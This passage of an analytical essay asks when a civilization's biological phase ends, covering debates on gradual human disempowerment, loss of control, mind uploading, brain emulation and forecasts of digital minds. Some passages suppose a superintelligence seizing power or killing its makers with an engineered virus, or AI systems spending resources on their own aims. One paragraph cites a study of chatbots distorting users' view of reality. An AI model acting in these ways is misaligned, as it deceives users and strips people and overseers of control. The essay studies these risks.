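Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their power this way but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to their human owners. If machines earn wages, governments can tax those wages. People with money will still decide what culture they pay for, and the heads of governments and AI companies will still have formal authority, with truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose it. So if AI does what its owners want, Davidson expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

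Losing power to a few tycoons and losing it to machines would both be disasters, but only the second would end the biological phase, because a planet run by a dozen people is still under biological control.

Davidson's argument about ownership is strong for the first generation of owners but weaker for later ones. Property rights depend on somebody being willing to enforce them, and a state with automated courts and police might need its wealthy citizens as little as its poor ones. A small ruling group would also have to stay in control for as long as the civilization lasts, which could be thousands of years.

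When Davidson tried to make the best case for the other side, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Users gain an advantage by giving their AI systems more freedom, and they come to accept AIs spending resources on their own aims. They stop wanting advisers who tell them otherwise. People who hold back own less of the economy each year. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, but it does not require AI that seeks power.

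In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that giving everyone a personal AI that faithfully represented their interests would help a little. But companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. At present a clever person can outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the most expensive corporate one. Kulveit thinks people would need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. A reader of the post asked why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders, and this remains the weakest point in the case for total disempowerment.

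In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that reinforce the loss of influence, but few that would oppose it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects similar resistance to AI, perhaps from skilled professionals who are better at organizing. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

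Jedlička is right that a smooth loss of control is unlikely. But the machine-breakers mostly failed, so history gives more reason to expect resistance than to expect it to succeed. Revolts have often depended on soldiers changing sides, and Kulveit and colleagues think automation would remove that check. Jedlička's point about countries is a bigger problem for anyone trying to date the loss of control, because if people lost control in one country and kept it in another for 200 years, there would be no obvious moment when the civilization as a whole lost it.

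Davidson also argues that people could respond to a gradual problem as it appeared. But the early signs may be misleadingly good. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions it makes, and how much it spends without supervision. These figures would show people becoming less necessary, but not whether people could still reverse the trend.

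Some evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge* (2026), in which Sharma and colleagues examine conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and identify patterns that undermine users' autonomy, such as distorting their view of reality. They distinguish this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit's group describes. Someone who takes a chatbot's bad advice can usually stop using the chatbot.

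Other critics question how much control humanity has to lose. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that Kulveit's group overrates how well institutions serve people now, and some writers hold that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. Nobody has ever steered civilization as a whole, but every king, company and army so far has needed large numbers of people to keep working, and those people could stop. This has given humanity at least a veto, which it would lose if machines could run everything without people.

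Finally, losing control might be a good thing. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a post by Kulveit (2025), compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a wise and well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. They may be right, but this doesn't change the date when control is lost. A people that gives its power to machines and can never get it back has lost control, even if it did so freely.

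### Too early, or never

A civilization could lose control before it has any human-level AI. Suppose that 120 years after its first radio, a planet relies on hundreds of separate programs to balance the power grid, distribute food, set drug doses and watch for missiles. None of them could hold a conversation. Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the danger in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine does the routine work and a person handles only the emergencies, the person gets too little practice to handle them. In this scenario, after two generations, nobody can do any of these jobs by hand.

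*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event. At this stage, though, the planet's people could still recover by training replacements while the programs keep running.

A planet could also be divided between two hostile states, each relying on missile defenses that react faster than any officer. The first state to put officers back in charge would become vulnerable, so both populations might want to make that change and be unable to. If they could never come to trust each other, they would have lost control of the decision that matters most, even though no machine had goals of its own. It is doubtful that the distrust would be permanent, since hostile states have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons.

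This case also shows a flaw in using loss of control as the end point. The biological phase would be over even though every intelligent being on the planet was still biological. A few hundred programs that can't hold a conversation would not make the planet postbiological in Dick's sense.

The opposite case is the civilization that built an obedient superintelligence 130 years after its first radio. It could let the machine make nearly every decision and still be in control, as long as it kept the means to live without the machine and could choose to do so. Its farmers, doctors and engineers would need enough practice to take over, which would be expensive and might seem pointless for thousands of years. If it kept this up, it would never reach this end point, and MacGowan and Ordway would be wrong. Nobody could confirm that it had succeeded for good, because a successful shutdown in year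 5,000 would prove only that people still had control then.

The end points therefore have no fixed order. The years below count from each imaginary civilization's first radio.

| Civilization | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival states locked into automated defenses | 150 | 160 | 120 |
| A superintelligence seizes power | 150 | 155 | 156 |
| A superintelligence stays obedient | 125 | 130 | Never |

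### Who decides in late 2026

On Earth, people still make the largest decisions about AI. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The decision shows that people can still withhold a model they have already paid to build. But it applied only to one model from one company, and competitors were free to continue.

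Several groups want governments to have more say over AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for US regulation to pace it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government block risky training, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

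These measures concern future models, but the reversibility test also covers whether people could withdraw models already in use. They probably could, because people still staff the farms, power stations and armies, although shutting down every data center that runs AI would be enormously expensive and require rival countries to cooperate. If loss of control is the end point, Earth's biological phase was still going on in its 126th year.

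## What would count as replacing biological minds

People who have lost control of their civilization may still be alive and numerous. Replacement goes further than losing control, but it can take several forms. Machines can outlive people, outnumber them, outthink them or outrank them, and these don't have to happen together.

### Four measures of replacement

By the strictest measure, replacement is complete when no biological minds remain. The other measures require only that most minds are non-biological, that machines do most of the thinking, or that the leading minds are machines.

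If a planet had eight billion people and ten million digital minds, each as able as a person but running a thousand times faster, the digital minds would do as much thinking as ten billion people. That would be 56% of the planet's total, although they would be only about one in 800 of its minds. If there were instead twenty billion digital minds running at a tenth of human speed, they would outnumber the people but do only a fifth of the thinking.

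| Planet | No biological minds remain | Most minds are non-biological | Machines do most of the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people, 10 million fast digital minds | No | No | Yes |
| 8 billion people, 20 billion slow digital minds | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 people on an island reserve, 1 billion digital minds at human speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 billion digital minds and no people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

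The table does not include which minds are leading as a measure, because the answer depends on what "leading" means and both meanings repeat an earlier end point. If the leading minds are the cleverest, machines lead as soon as a civilization builds a superintelligence. If they are the ones in charge, machines lead once people have lost control to them.

Extinction is the clearest measure, but biological minds can go extinct without being replaced. Garrett's nuclear war would destroy both people and machines, leaving nothing to take people's place. Extinction can also put the end far too late, since the thousand islanders in the table could prolong their planet's biological phase for as long as they had children.

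Dick's definition requires only that machines be the majority, so biological minds don't have to die out. Their population could even grow, as long as the number of machines grew faster. The definition also applies to the universe as a whole, so it doesn't determine when machines have replaced biological minds in any particular civilization.

Counting minds is harder when they can be copied. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many books print it. He held that a fresh copy of someone is not a second person, but that two copies become different people as their experiences diverge. On this view, copying one program ten billion times would not by itself create a machine majority, but the copies might become one after a year of separate experiences. If every running program counts as a mind, however, machines would be the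 majority as soon as the copies were running.

Measuring the share of thinking avoids this problem but requires a common unit. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) measured the brain in computer instructions. The retina sends about a million signals ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to reproduce each one, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. To scale the retina figure up to the whole brain, he compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gives ten trillion instructions per second.

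By that estimate, machines on a planet of eight billion people would do most of the thinking once they ran more than 8 × 10²² instructions per second. The threshold could be ten times higher or lower, depending on which ratio is right. Instruction counts also include work that hardly anyone would call thinking, such as rendering films.

### Implants, uploads and engineered brains

All these measures work only if we can tell a biological mind from a non-biological one. In mixed cases, it helps to ask separately whether the mind, the person and the substrate have changed. The mind here is a set of abilities, memories and experiences, and the person is the individual who has them. A perfect duplicate of you would have the same kind of mind but be a different person.

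A patient with a chip in a damaged memory region remembers more than before, and hardly anyone would doubt that she is the same person, even though her brain is now partly silicon. A civilization full of such people would belong in Dick's hybrid stage, but he didn't specify how much of a brain could be silicon before its owner no longer counted as flesh and blood.

Moravec imagined replacing the whole brain. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans the top few millimeters of the brain and writes a program that simulates them. The patient presses a button to let the simulation take over from the living tissue, and should feel no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes up in an artificial one.

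In his other version, the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, which means a billion operations for a brain of 100 billion neurons. Philosophers often discuss replacing one neuron at a time. In every version, the substrate changes completely while the patient goes on behaving as before. Moravec was sure that the mind and the person survive, but both claims are disputed.

Uploading can also skip the intermediate stages. In one method from Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. If the simulation is equally accurate, this upload has as good a claim to a mind as Moravec's patient. Whether the upload is the same person as the original is less clear, because the brain and the computer never worked together as one system.

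Engineering can also change a mind without changing its substrate. Suppose doctors gradually improve a woman's neurons until she becomes a superintelligence. Her mind is vastly different, but it still runs on living tissue. Chalmers thinks a person could survive such a change if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. A superintelligent brain that engineers grew from a new design would belong to a new person.

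Moravec thought the difference between living and artificial brains would stop mattering once engineers could build with any material. A genetically engineered superhuman would then be "just a second-rate kind of robot", handicapped because its makers had to use protein.

| Case | Mind | Person | Substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory implant | Almost unchanged | Same | Slightly changed |
| Gradual replacement of the brain | Same behavior, experience disputed | Probably the same, if still conscious | Completely changed |
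| Upload from a frozen brain | Same behavior, experience disputed | Disputed | Completely changed |
| Gradually improved biological brain | Greatly changed | Probably the same | Still living tissue |
| Biological brain grown from a new design | New | New | Living tissue |

### Does the material matter?

Whether anyone is left after Moravec's operation depends on what a mind requires. Functionalists hold that the right organization is enough. On their view, a state is a pain, for example, because of how it interacts with sensations, actions and other mental states, whatever material it occurs in. Many functionalists add that this organization is computational, so a silicon chip running the right program would have experiences.

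Biological theorists hold that consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be a creature, depends on living matter. The philosopher John Searle argued that a set of water pipes could reproduce the brain's organization without being conscious. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) answers this kind of example by noting that 100 billion neurons do produce experience, though this seems just as strange.

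Chalmers then used gradual replacement to argue for functionalism. If a silicon duplicate of your brain would have no experiences, your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade as a surgeon replaces your neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth could switch all your experience on and off, which would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature.

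If experience fades, then at some stage you would be watching a basketball game and exclaiming about the bright red uniforms while seeing only a faint pink. You would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing. Chalmers found this very implausible too, and concluded that the experience stays throughout. His argument rests on plausibility, and he did not claim to have proved the conclusion.

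The philosopher Ned Block replied that the argument assumes what it is meant to show. If the material matters, the patient's experience would change during the operation, and the patient might not notice. Andreas Mogensen offers another reply in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, which relies on an assumption about the holistic structure of the brain activity behind consciousness. He calls the need for that assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

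Other critics doubt that a chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several reasons in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would need to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from a buildup of damaging molecules, which ties their signals to their metabolism. If the chips behave even slightly differently, the patient may too, and Chalmers's argument no longer applies.

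A functionalist can answer that the surgeon should copy the brain in finer detail. But the more detail the copy needs, the fewer materials can reproduce it. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could hold even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells are conscious, because no other material may be able to support the right organization. Functionalism could therefore be true even if silicon minds are impossible.

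Seth thinks only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He allows that life need not be carbon-based and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but do not disprove it.

Biological theorists disagree about which features of life matter. Seth relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its own inputs. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks relying on this theory is probably a mistake. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

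In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many different substrates, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if only ours could support consciousness. If several substrates can support it, anyone who rules out computer chips has to explain why that particular difference matters. This is a strong argument against the view that consciousness requires our own chemistry, but it is weaker against Seth, who can accept that all of these aliens are conscious because they are alive.

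Chalmers's argument supports consciousness only in machines that closely copy a brain's organization. Engineers who build an AI from scratch may organize it quite differently, so even a functionalist would need separate reasons to believe that it is conscious.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Schneider asked in Nautilus whether superintelligent machines would be conscious. Silicon might have the wrong chemistry for consciousness. Even if it could support consciousness, the features that make a machine intelligent may not be the ones that make it conscious, so somebody might have to engineer consciousness deliberately. Companies could have good reasons not to, since using conscious robots to clean up nuclear reactors, for example, could lead to accusations of slavery.

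She also suggested that a superintelligence might eliminate consciousness to save effort. People need conscious attention mostly for new and difficult tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it. A machine that had mastered everything might never need it. If this argument is right, consciousness may be a "blip" in cosmic history. It is the weakest of her reasons, though, because a machine that explores the universe or works on unsolved problems would keep facing new tasks.

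Schneider proposed testing whether chips can support conscious experience by having surgeons put them into regions of the brain that support conscious functions. If patients lost some kind of experience, that would be evidence that those chips can't support it. But a chip that copied the tissue perfectly would also reproduce the tissue's effects on what the patient says, so the patient would report no loss whether or not there was one. And if a patient did report a loss, the reason might be that the chip copied the tissue badly.

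Dick's claim that most intelligence is artificial could be true even if the machines were unconscious. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and by that definition a machine can be highly intelligent without feeling anything. Unlike Maudlin's objection about look-up tables, Schneider's question about consciousness doesn't undermine Dick's claim, because she accepts that the machines are intelligent.

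But if a mind has to have experiences and no machine is conscious, the claim that most *minds* are artificial would be false. On Dick's estimate that one civilization in a million is biological, almost all intelligence would be artificial, but every mind would belong to that one civilization. A radio telescope could not detect whether the machines were conscious, so Shostak's advice about where to search would be just as good. Anyone who finds the hypothesis comforting because it means that the universe is full of thinkers would have much less reason to.

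A civilization's biological minds could disappear without anything replacing them. If its last biological person died and only unconscious machines remained, its biological phase would be over by the measure of extinction. Non-biological minds would not have become the majority, however, because there would be no minds left.

Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people will believe. But if the biological theorists are correct and an accurate upload feels nothing, it would still tell its family that it felt fine. Reassured by such reports, a whole population could gradually choose to upload itself, until no one was conscious.

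### Becoming machines or building them

If uploads are conscious, a civilization can leave biology behind in two ways. Its people can become machines, as Kurzweil expects, or they can build new machines and die out. Moravec blurs the difference when he speaks of "descendants", because his "mind children" include machines that were never biological people. Dick also blurred it when he suggested expanding the definition of humanity to include our artificial progeny.

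The argument that people survive uploading starts from what Moravec called pattern identity. He held that a person is the process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly". In this view, a person survives as long as that process is preserved.

Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain with silicon every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all. If he can survive the process over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it in an hour, a second or all at once. Chalmers acknowledges that this is a slippery-slope argument, and that someone could reply that Dave survives less and less with each step.

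He also gives the opposite case. If a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, there are two conscious beings afterward, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave would naturally keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave. If DigiDave is only a copy when BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could make DigiDave the original.

The philosopher Eric Olson takes this side in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. He imagines two Wittgenstein societies that have the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica it can question without distressing the real Wittgenstein, while the Austrian society wants to bring the real Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. Nothing the societies could do differently would give one a replica and the other the original. Olson thinks the underlying problem is that people are material things, probably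 animals, and that a material thing can't survive if all its matter changes at once. He thinks a person can't be sent by telegraph for the same reason a shoe can't.

Olson's argument about matter is much weaker against gradual uploading, which preserves some of the old material at each step. He doubts that anyone believes people could survive gradual uploading but not instant uploading, but Chalmers comes close to this view. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain all at once.

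Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether a traveler survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned toward survival and 31% death. Survival was the more common answer among those who thought personal identity depends on psychology (67% to 22%), and death was more common among those who thought it depends on biology (70% to 12%).

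*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that supporters of mind uploading rely on two incompatible views. They think uploading is possible because a person is only a pattern. But they want it because they expect to survive it, and the paper argues that survival matters only if identity is more than a pattern.

If a whole population uploads itself, the biological phase ends on either view, because nobody's mind runs on neurons any more. The two sides disagree about whether the people survive. If Moravec is right, the same citizens could keep their marriages, debts and government. Olson's view implies that everyone has died and that the computers contain strangers with false memories of having been alive. That outcome would be much like replacement by machines built from scratch, except that the uploads would resemble the people who died.

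Even if everyone survives, people who were once biological may soon be outnumbered. If eight billion people upload themselves and new digital minds increase the population by 1% a year, the formerly biological people will be a minority after 70 years. Moravec expected them to lose their separate identities too, as people exchanged memories until most of what each person remembered had happened to someone else.

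## How long replacement could take

Replacing a planet's biological minds could take a few years or a few thousand, depending on how it happens. Machines might kill everyone, people might upload themselves, digital minds might multiply until people are a small minority, or people might have too few children to keep up their numbers. Replacement would never be complete if people and digital minds lived side by side forever, which is also possible.

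### Killing everyone

Replacement would be quickest if a superintelligence killed its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus like the one Garrett described. Covid-19 reached every inhabited continent within three months of the first reported cases, and a virus designed to spread could do the same. People in submarines, polar stations and remote valleys would be harder to reach, so the last deaths might come years after the first, though nobody has evidence for a more exact figure.

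Machines that killed nearly everyone would still have to keep the survivors from rebuilding the population. A virus that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million, and if their number grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 700 years. The machines would also have to become self-sustaining before they killed the people who maintain them, or humanity would go extinct without being replaced. Building an economy that can run without people could easily take longer than killing them.

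### The steps of uploading

Uploading is slower, because nobody can do it yet. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the first detailed roadmap, followed a workshop where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what uploading would require. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran simulations with different assumptions about funding, scanning, computing and neuroscience. He found a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

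Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed what had changed since the roadmap. The basic procedure has three steps:

- Scan. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
- Reconstruct. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images and finds where neurons connect. People then correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
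- Simulate. A program represents each neuron by equations and lets the neurons signal to one another, ideally while connected to a simulated body.

The map shows which neurons connect but not how each one behaves, so researchers also need to record the brain's activity before they scan it. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, and then scanned the same brain. The scan destroys the brain, so the fish did not survive, and a person would not either.

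### Flies, mice and people

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | About 300 | Complete |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimeter of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain |

The most recent large map is from September 2026 and covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings. It has 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and imaging it took seven electron microscopes running for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. FlyWire, an earlier project, had mapped 139,255 neurons in a female's brain by October 2024. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly. At the same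 speed per neuron, imaging one would take 3.6 million microscopes running for a year, and human neurons are also much bigger.

Within days of the fly map's release, people posted videos of virtual flies that played computer games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the game-playing fly said that it had learned a single music track and couldn't play others. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not each connection's exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. One serious model, published in 2024, gave every neuron the same properties and still reproduced part of a fly's response to sugar. That is impressive for such a crude model, but it is only a small part of what a fly does, which includes flying, courting and learning.

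Recording brain activity is even further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. The best recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, half the neurons in the worm, and about 1% in mice. The team expects whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult, so for larger brains researchers will have to learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry.

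Researchers can already simulate a network the size of a human brain, but they can't yet reproduce a particular person's. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it would really have.

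The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, also relies on scans of living people. It plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project calls the result a "digital twin", but the imaging can't distinguish single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a model that only imitates outputs to a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits.

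Schons guesses that a convincing emulation of a mouse brain could arrive in the 2030s and one of a human brain by the late 2040s, but he allows that the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute also says human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if" and is likely a few decades away. The two estimates aren't independent, because the institute was describing the report that Schons helped to write. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work dramatically, since much of it involves handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. He may be underestimating superintelligence, which might find a method that needs far less tissue work.

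He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so each would be a new digital mind rather than a copy of a particular person. Their owners could run thousands of copies of them long before anyone could upload themselves.

### Cost and consent

Schons estimates that, at today's equipment costs, the first wiring map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. For mass uploading, the price would have to be low enough for societies to pay for everyone. About 60 million people die each year, and scanning all of them at $100,000 each would cost $6 trillion, or roughly 5% of world economic output. Getting from $10 billion to $100,000 per scan would require the price to fall by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 halvings.

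Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the price has halved roughly every five years. Another 17 halvings would take about 85 years at that pace, or 17 years if the price halved every year. A faster pace is plausible, because Google's PATHFINDER software recently cut human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

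The need for consent could cause a longer delay. Since scanning destroys the brain, many people might agree to it only when they are about to die or already dead. With a constant population of eight billion and 60 million deaths a year, uploads would outnumber living people after about 133 years if everyone agreed to be scanned at death, 267 years if half did, and more than 1,300 years if one in ten did. These figures assume that uploads never copy themselves. Cheaper technology would not shorten this wait, but a method that left people alive might, since more of them would probably agree to it. Even if everyone consented, uploading at death would not eliminate the biological population as long as people kept having children.

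### Forecasts of digital minds

Digital minds could come to outnumber humans without anyone dying. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin quote a warning that digital minds could reproduce fast enough to "vastly outnumber humans in a relatively short time". *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives the most detailed forecasts of this, based on a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters.

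The survey counted a computer system as a digital mind only if it was capable of subjective experience and had at least roughly a typical human's capacity to benefit or be harmed. Anyone who thinks that subjective experience requires living tissue would therefore expect no digital minds. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. For the creation of the first digital mind, the median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

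The median for 2040 varied widely between groups. It was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to be conclusive, but Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important, so the lower figures deserve some weight.

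They then asked how soon the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, without "never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
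| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few respondents expected the growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. The medians imply that digital minds would match today's eight billion people between five and ten years after the first one appears.

Those figures measure welfare capacity, not the number of minds. A machine that could suffer as much as a thousand people would count as a thousand people. Most respondents doubted that machines with more than a thousand times human capacity would make up much of the total within ten years, but even modest differences in capacity between minds would make the two counts differ.

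Respondents expected fast growth mainly because whoever trained the first digital mind would already have the computers to run many copies. One line of reasoning in the survey was based on an estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion digital minds would need 10²⁷. Another estimate in the same reasoning was that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year.

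Electricity could be a bigger obstacle. If each mind needed one kilowatt, about as much as a leading AI chip uses, ten billion minds would need ten terawatts, around three times the world's average electricity output today. The machines would have to become much more efficient, or their owners would have to build many more power stations. Respondents also said there might be little demand for conscious machines, since unconscious ones could do most jobs equally well.

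Another forecast compares stored data instead of minds. In *Information in the Biosphere*, Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp estimated in 2016 that digital storage would match the information in the DNA of every cell on Earth in about 110 years if storage kept growing by 30–40% a year. That is roughly year 225 on the count from 1900. This crossover would not mean that machines had replaced humans, because neither stored data nor DNA is a mind. By 2014, the world's digital storage already held about 500 times as much information as the genomes of all living humans, without replacing them.

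### A decade or two millennia

The following calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. Suppose that a planet has a million digital minds and ten billion people. The digital minds need to multiply by 10,000 to match the people, and the people would have to shrink by a factor of 10,000 to fall to a million. If either population changes at a steady rate r per year, the time for a ten-thousandfold change is:

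t = ln(10,000)/r, or about 9.2/r

| Change | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds grow from 1 million to 10 billion | Double every year | About 13 years |
| Digital minds grow from 1 million to 10 billion | 1% a year | About 930 years |
| People decline from 10 billion to 1 million | 1% a year | About 920 years |
| People decline from 10 billion to 1 million | 0.5% a year | About 1,840 years |

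Low birth rates alone could cause a decline like this, without anyone forcing it. With 30 years between generations, a population shrinks by about 1% a year if women have 1.55 children on average, and by 0.5% if they have 1.8. Many countries are already below 1.55. South Korea's 2024 fertility rate of about 0.75 would shrink a population by 3.4% a year, taking it from ten billion to a million in about 270 years.

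Both changes could happen on the same planet. If the digital minds double every year while the people decline by 1%, machines become the majority in year 13, when there are still almost nine billion people. The number of people falls to one million only in year 920. At the same rate, the last person would die around year 2,300, although a constant percentage decline stops making sense when only a few dozen people are left. Replacement therefore takes 13 years if it means a machine majority and about 2,300 if it means extinction.

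### Living side by side

If biological and digital minds coexist, replacement has no rate because it stops before it finishes. In the simplest case, nobody ever creates a digital mind. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave this a median chance of 20% when asked which type of digital mind would come first. Digital minds could also become numerous and then level off. One respondent suggested that people might want only one digital companion each. If everyone had one and there were no other demand, there would be as many digital minds as people, and a few people wanting a second companion would be enough to make digital minds the majority.

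In *Electronic E.T.*, Shostak expected thinking machines to leave their makers' planets for places with more energy, such as the centers of galaxies. He suggested that only simple life might remain behind, because he thought the intelligent inhabitants would have gone digital. But any who refused could have the planet to themselves. The civilization might then be almost entirely artificial, even though the intelligent life on its home planet was still biological.

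### What could stop it

A law could ban digital minds or limit the number people create. A temporary ban adds only its own length, so a pause of 50 years would turn the 13 years in the illustration into 63. But if a law permanently limited growth in the number of digital minds to 1% a year, they would need more than nine centuries to reach ten billion.

Caviola and Saad describe one scenario in which companies create a million digital minds within five years, people realize what has happened, and society decides to stop. The number then stays level or falls, and remains below the equivalent of a billion humans for hundreds of years. Other respondents doubted that governments would coordinate well enough to prevent rapid growth. That doubt is reasonable because a single country with enough computers could create more digital minds than there are people in the world.

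Fukuyama argued for regulating biotechnology because, as Dick summarizes it, he feared a "posthuman future" brought about by brain science, drugs that control behavior, longer lives and genetic engineering. That fear is a reason to restrict uploading and brain enhancement, which change people, but less clearly a reason to restrict separate machines, which can leave people unchanged. Even if a government followed Fukuyama's advice, machines could still outnumber people in 13 years.

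People who believe that the soul can't be copied, or who are attached to their bodies, may refuse to be uploaded. Dick thought that enthusiasts such as Moravec and Kurzweil might underestimate this resistance, and pointed out that the American dispute over abortion is minor compared with the replacement of the species. Even if a billion people refused, they would not slow a data center that copies machines, but they could prevent extinction, especially if they had large families.

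### Whether a few dissenters matter

Dick replied that such objections may fade in the long run, relying on his Intelligence Principle. He warned that a society that passes up greater intelligence does so "at its own peril", because others will outcompete it. On this view, a few people who hold out against machines make no difference after a thousand years.

This is right if replacement means a machine majority. In the illustration, ten million people living without machines would change the date of that majority by less than a day. It is also right about bans, because a few people who break one can create a population of digital minds that soon outnumbers everyone who obeyed.

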